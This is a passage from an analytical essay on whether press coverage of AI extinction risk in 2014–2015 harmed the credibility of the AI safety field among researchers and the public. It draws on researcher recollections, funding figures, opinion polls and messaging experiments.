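| Freitas-Groff, August 2017 | No | No policy to ask for, bad regulation, too early |
| Answers on Less Wrong, 2023 | No | Too few people, no policy to ask for, distrust of mass persuasion |
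| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2023 and 2024 | No | Mistrust of governments, preference for technical work |
| Transformer, April 2026 | To Bostrom's book, but not to the coverage | Fear of a race, faith in a small group |

Karnofsky is the only one who was almost certainly referring to this coverage and who gave it as a reason to be careful. Wiblin may also have been thinking of it, but by 2017 he could have been complaining about newer articles. The only evidence connecting FLI to the coverage is the date of the conference.

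People who avoided journalists for fear of looking silly had little reason to say so publicly, though. Wiblin remarked to Brundage that much of the latest thinking on AI strategy was not public, partly because people did not want to publicise their views. The coverage may therefore have frightened more people than the written record suggests. But those who did explain themselves had plenty of other reasons, and some of them had feared looking like cranks since at least 2010. The coverage seems more likely to have strengthened an old worry than to have created a new one.

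Several of the best-known people in the field kept speaking publicly. Russell debated with Atkinson in June 2015, announced the open letter on autonomous weapons in July, answered ITIF in December and argued with Etzioni in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016. Tegmark responded to bad articles by publishing a list of their misconceptions. Bostrom gave a TED talk, which Wiblin's guide recommended to beginners. FLI had kept journalists out of its conference in January 2015, but it gave them the weapons letter in July.

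MIRI took longer to support public campaigning. By the spring of 2026, Soares and Yudkowsky had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and Soares had spoken at a street protest in San Francisco, as Transformer reported.

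## Did publicity make the cause look crankish?

A cause looks crankish when people dismiss it because of who is speaking, or how, before they have heard the argument. People can also think a cause is wrong, or dislike it, without finding it crankish. Ng thought the warnings were wrong about timing, and anyone could examine his reasons. Atkinson disliked the warnings because he feared that politicians would believe them, which nobody fears about a cause they consider crankish.

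A rough test of whether publicity hurt the cause is to imagine a more respectable person making the same argument in a calmer voice. If people would then listen, the cause has lost standing with serious people because of how someone publicised it. The test doesn't measure the merit of the argument, since a warning can look crankish or distinguished whether or not it is true.

### The argument for avoiding publicity

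Karnofsky and Wiblin each gave part of a case for keeping AI risk out of the popular press. In full, it has four premises:

1. The coverage of 2014 and 2015 put film imagery and famous outsiders in front of a mass audience.
2. This lowered the concern's standing with AI researchers.
3. Progress on AI safety depended on those researchers.
4. The loss was greater than anything the publicity gained.

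If all four are true, the safety community would have been better off without the coverage. But even if MIRI had turned down every interview, the headlines about Musk and Hawking would still have appeared.

The premise about films and famous people is mostly true. *Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, cites a 2020 study by Neri and Cozman of how talk about AI risk spread on social media. The study found that warnings of possible harm went viral when the speaker seemed to have expertise and authority, as in Hawking's 2014 interview, while actual harms from AI did not.

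But the public already knew about killer robots from films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a CBS News survey from 2016 in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Many of the others would have thought of Skynet even without the pictures printed alongside the articles. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a paper about whether the debate on superintelligence was legitimate, points out that Hawking and his co-writers had also used films to explain their warnings.

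"Mass audience" is also a little strong. The Monmouth University Poll interviewed 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, five months after Musk's remark. It found that 30% had never heard the term "artificial intelligence" and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. This matters less for the rest of the argument, because AI researchers certainly saw the stories and complained about them.

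### Whether researchers thought less of the subject

The crucial second premise requires that concern about AI risk had some standing to lose, but it had rather little. Many people already found MIRI wacky years before the headlines, and Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell wrote in August 2015 that mainstream computer scientists had paid the risks only limited attention before FLI's open letter.

In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the AAAI, the field's largest society, considered the long-term future of AI. Its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, but they took the concern seriously enough to think that more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems would be valuable. Before 2014, the concern met with some measured doubt and some ridicule, but mostly with silence.

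David Krueger, who was starting out in machine learning at the time, remembers AI researchers widely criticising *Superintelligence* and often dismissing it as "philosophy". By 2016 the people he met were polite. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and mention their own work on computer vision. Krueger found this bizarre, and felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult and that they wanted to change the subject.

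Krueger remembers mockery of the concern about AI risk turning into politeness during the years when the coverage was heaviest. If Terminator pictures had been ruining the concern's reputation, one would expect the reverse. Krueger also recalls that Bengio moved fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to thinking that a few people should probably work on it.

This is one person's memory, about ten years later, and Krueger was on the side of the people giving the warnings. Politeness isn't the same as respect, either, since someone who mocks an argument may have heard it, while someone who changes the subject has not. By the definition above, the polite strangers of 2016 may have found Krueger *more* crankish than the mockers had. The subject's reputation may also have been improving for other reasons, and might have improved faster without the publicity about robots.

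Researchers had other reasons to keep their distance, and some explain more than the publicity does. Most thought human-level AI was very far off, so urgent talk of extinction would have sounded odd to them whoever was talking. If this was the main reason, researchers should have changed their minds as AI improved, whatever the newspapers printed. Hinton and Bengio did so in 2023. Krueger himself attributes the change to large language models, which he thinks finally showed the field that the problems were real.

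Professional interest may have played a part as well. Deep learning was unfashionable until 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krueger suspects that the pioneers of deep learning, who were finally having some success, did not want to hear that it might be dangerous. Bengio's worry about scaring off investors and students is consistent with this. But DeepMind's founders had at least as much to lose, and they took safety seriously.

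Distrust of philosophers doesn't fully explain Bostrom's poor reception, because Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, was dismissed too. Russell had raised the subject on a panel at an AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book and the headlines. Krueger recalls that the deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a believer in "good old-fashioned AI", meaning methods from before machine learning took over. They were reacting to the speaker, but press coverage didn't cause this. Their reaction also suggests that people who didn't want to hear the argument could find something wrong with whoever made it.

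On this evidence, the publicity was at most one of several causes of the subject's poor reputation, and there is no sign that it made that reputation worse.

### What the safety community gained

Progress on AI risk may have depended on AI researchers. GiveWell's staff noted in 2015 that very little of the work on these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Established researchers also supervise students, review papers and decide whom to hire, so a young researcher who works on a subject they find embarrassing may struggle to build a career.

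Ridicule does real damage to a small field only if it reaches the people who might have joined, or those with power over them. Wiblin thought that fewer than 100 people worked directly on AI safety in 2017. Suppose silly headlines put off 2,000 researchers who would never have worked on safety anyway, and attract 50 who then do. The subject's average standing would fall, but the field would grow by more than half.

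Assessing the final premise requires comparing losses with gains. The gains of 2015 are fairly well documented, although the publicity didn't cause all of them.

| Gain | Size | Part played by publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's gift for safety research | $10 million | Probably small, since Musk knew Bostrom's book and attended FLI's closed conference |
| Applications to FLI for a share of it | More than 300, for nearly $100 million | Unclear, since the money was a reason to apply |
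| Signatures on FLI's January letter | Nearly 7,000 by the winter | Probably some, since anyone could sign |
| Leverhulme Trust's grant | $15 million | Unknown |
| OpenAI's founding pledge | $1 billion | Unclear, though Musk was a founder |

These were very large sums for such a small field. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and FHI had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk's gift was more than four times that combined total, and Karnofsky's colleagues reported requests for more than forty times the total. The requests are also evidence about the field's reputation. Many academics will apply for whatever funding is available, but a researcher who thought the subject disgraceful would presumably have hesitated to apply to an institute devoted to existential risk.

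Whether OpenAI's $1 billion counts as a gain depends on whether the company made AI safer. Some people in the safety community consider it a disaster, and point out that people worried about unsafe AI founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and then built the most powerful systems in the world. If these critics are right, this loss could outweigh everything else in the table, though it has nothing to do with looking crankish.

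Krueger thinks the problem gained some academic legitimacy in 2016 from the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. *Concrete Problems* dealt with accidents in ordinary systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, and argued that discussing them did not require invoking superintelligence. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper with others, had advised GiveWell's staff on the subject in 2015.

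In 2016 researchers at Google and OpenAI put their names to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which would be surprising if two years of headlines had made the subject untouchable. But the paper made the subject respectable partly by leaving out the talk of extinction that had made headlines. That omission is some of the best evidence that such talk hurt the cause's credibility, though the harm could have come from the idea itself rather than from the way newspapers illustrated it.

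Nobody has counted the people the publicity put off. A student who saw a red-eyed robot above an article in 2015 and decided to work on something else left no record of the decision. So anyone comparing the losses with the gains has to guess at the losses, though figures exist for the gains.

### Nothing to compare it with

Nobody asked the same researchers the same questions before and after the coverage, say in March 2014 and March 2015, so it is not known whether it changed their attitudes. Such a survey could have asked whether they would let a student write a thesis on losing control of AI, or would be embarrassed if a colleague saw them at a workshop on it. Müller and Bostrom conducted their poll too early, and asked when advanced AI would arrive and how it would turn out. Etzioni surveyed a different group in 2016 and asked about the arrival date.

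There is no comparison case for judging whether publicity made the cause look crankish. A good one would be a field with an equally strange argument, equally few researchers and no famous supporters that stayed out of the newspapers for two years. One could then see which field won more respect.

The effect of publicity is also hard to isolate because Bostrom's book, Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", Hawking's interview, the closed conference, the open letter and the $10 million donation all came within about six months, while deep learning was improving quickly. If researchers had a higher opinion of the subject by 2016, any of these could be the reason. The headlines could have done harm throughout, but less than the good done by the book and the donation.

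### The public's view

Pollsters asked the public the same question twice, though both times after the warnings. In 2015 the Monmouth University Poll asked Americans how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and in January 2023 it repeated the question to 805 adults (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). YouGov (2025) reports answers to a similar question, which the company first asked in 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the newest figures.

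| Poll | Date | Possible outcome | Very worried or concerned | Very or somewhat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | March–April 2015 | AI threatens the existence of the human race | 16% | 44% |
| Monmouth University Poll | January 2023 | Same | 25% | 55% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI causes the end of the human race | 19% | 46% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | Same | 16% | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Future AI threatens human survival | 38% | 73% |

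Only rows from the same pollster are comparable. Monmouth's rise of 11 points is too large to be sampling error, since the margins were about 3 points in 2015 and 6 in 2023. But the polls were eight years apart, and ChatGPT came out two months before the second, so the rise may have little to do with Hawking. Worry has not grown steadily since then. YouGov's figure dropped to 37% in March 2025 and was back at 43% three months later. Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with because it asked whether future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. The poll also followed news of rogue AI agents.

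Other polls from that month also show that the fear is now common. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

A fear that 44% of adults shared was hardly a fringe belief, even in 2015, but people could still find it funny. In another poll, about robot films, CBS News asked Americans where they would take refuge from a robot army. The nearest military base came first with 32%, while 3% chose Stephen Hawking's house and 14% said they would welcome their new overlords. In the same poll, 30% thought artificial intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence.

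Monmouth's 2015 figures also allow a test of how the news affected people, though a crude one, because the question was about AI news in general and only about 120 people had heard a lot of it. Of those who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 44% were worried about the human race, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. These differences are too small to mean anything. If the coverage had frightened people, or made them laugh at the idea, the figure for those who had heard the most should have stood out. Some advocates of outreach have since argued that even mocking articles help, because people tend to believe what they hear often, but these figures don't support that either.

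Education made a much larger difference. Only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Graduates are the part of the public most like AI researchers, so this gap would fit with educated people thinking the warnings silly. Graduates may also have known more about how limited AI was in 2015, or have felt that technology usually worked out well for people like them.

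Public fear of AI can also become partisan, which is a different problem from looking crankish. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

### Experiments with frightening messages

An experiment can provide a comparison that the events of 2014 and 2015 lack. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran a simple one with 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one news article or video about AI risk. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

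There was no control group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the organisers hoped for. The organisers also did not check how long the effect lasted. Still, the average participant did not react to the news by dismissing the danger.

The group also asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. More than 90% didn't mention AI or robots, and instead named climate change, asteroids and pandemics. Monmouth found at about the same time that 55% of Americans said they were worried about AI when asked about it. Eight years after newspapers covered the fear widely, most people would admit to it but seldom thought about it.

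*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises a better-designed experiment from its author's master's dissertation at Oxford. The author randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three read a frightening, a hopeful or a mixed article about AI risk. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

The frightening article had the largest effect. The share of people who chose 1 was a third of that in the control group, and 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the article less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

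This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring crankishness, and it complicates the argument for avoiding publicity. A frightening article can lose credibility and still persuade members of the public. It may not persuade machine-learning professors, who have more reasons of their own to reject it. The author asked readers to be cautious, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have made the difference.

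Campaigners who want people to act have found warnings of extinction less useful. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about existential risk did worst.

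Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and wanted messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, and that films have made an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains". Their test can't confirm either explanation. Participants had to reject one message in every set, so existential risk could come last without putting anybody off. People may find the end of the world believable and still care more about their children's safety.

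None of these experiments directly tests the effect of Terminator imagery. The Observatory and the Oxford author varied what people read or watched about AI risk, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of headlines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares descriptions that make AI sound human with ones that don't, and also uses a separate set of doomsday articles to check whether one reading session can change opinions at all.

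Research on autonomous weapons has come closer to testing the influence of films. An article on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, describes a split-sample survey of 1,000 Americans testing whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more afraid of such weapons. Good Authority describes an experiment on whether science fiction affects the debate over banning them. The results may not apply to fears about superintelligence, since a person can fear an armed drone without having any opinion about superintelligence.

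Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that people who watched science fiction had more reservations about robots, while Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that they were more supportive of AI. Neither survey shows whether the films changed viewers' attitudes, because people choose what they watch.

A cheap experiment could test directly whether this kind of publicity makes the cause look crankish. A few hundred machine-learning researchers would read the same sober article about AI risk, half of them with a picture of a metal skeleton printed above it, and say whether the author deserved a hearing.
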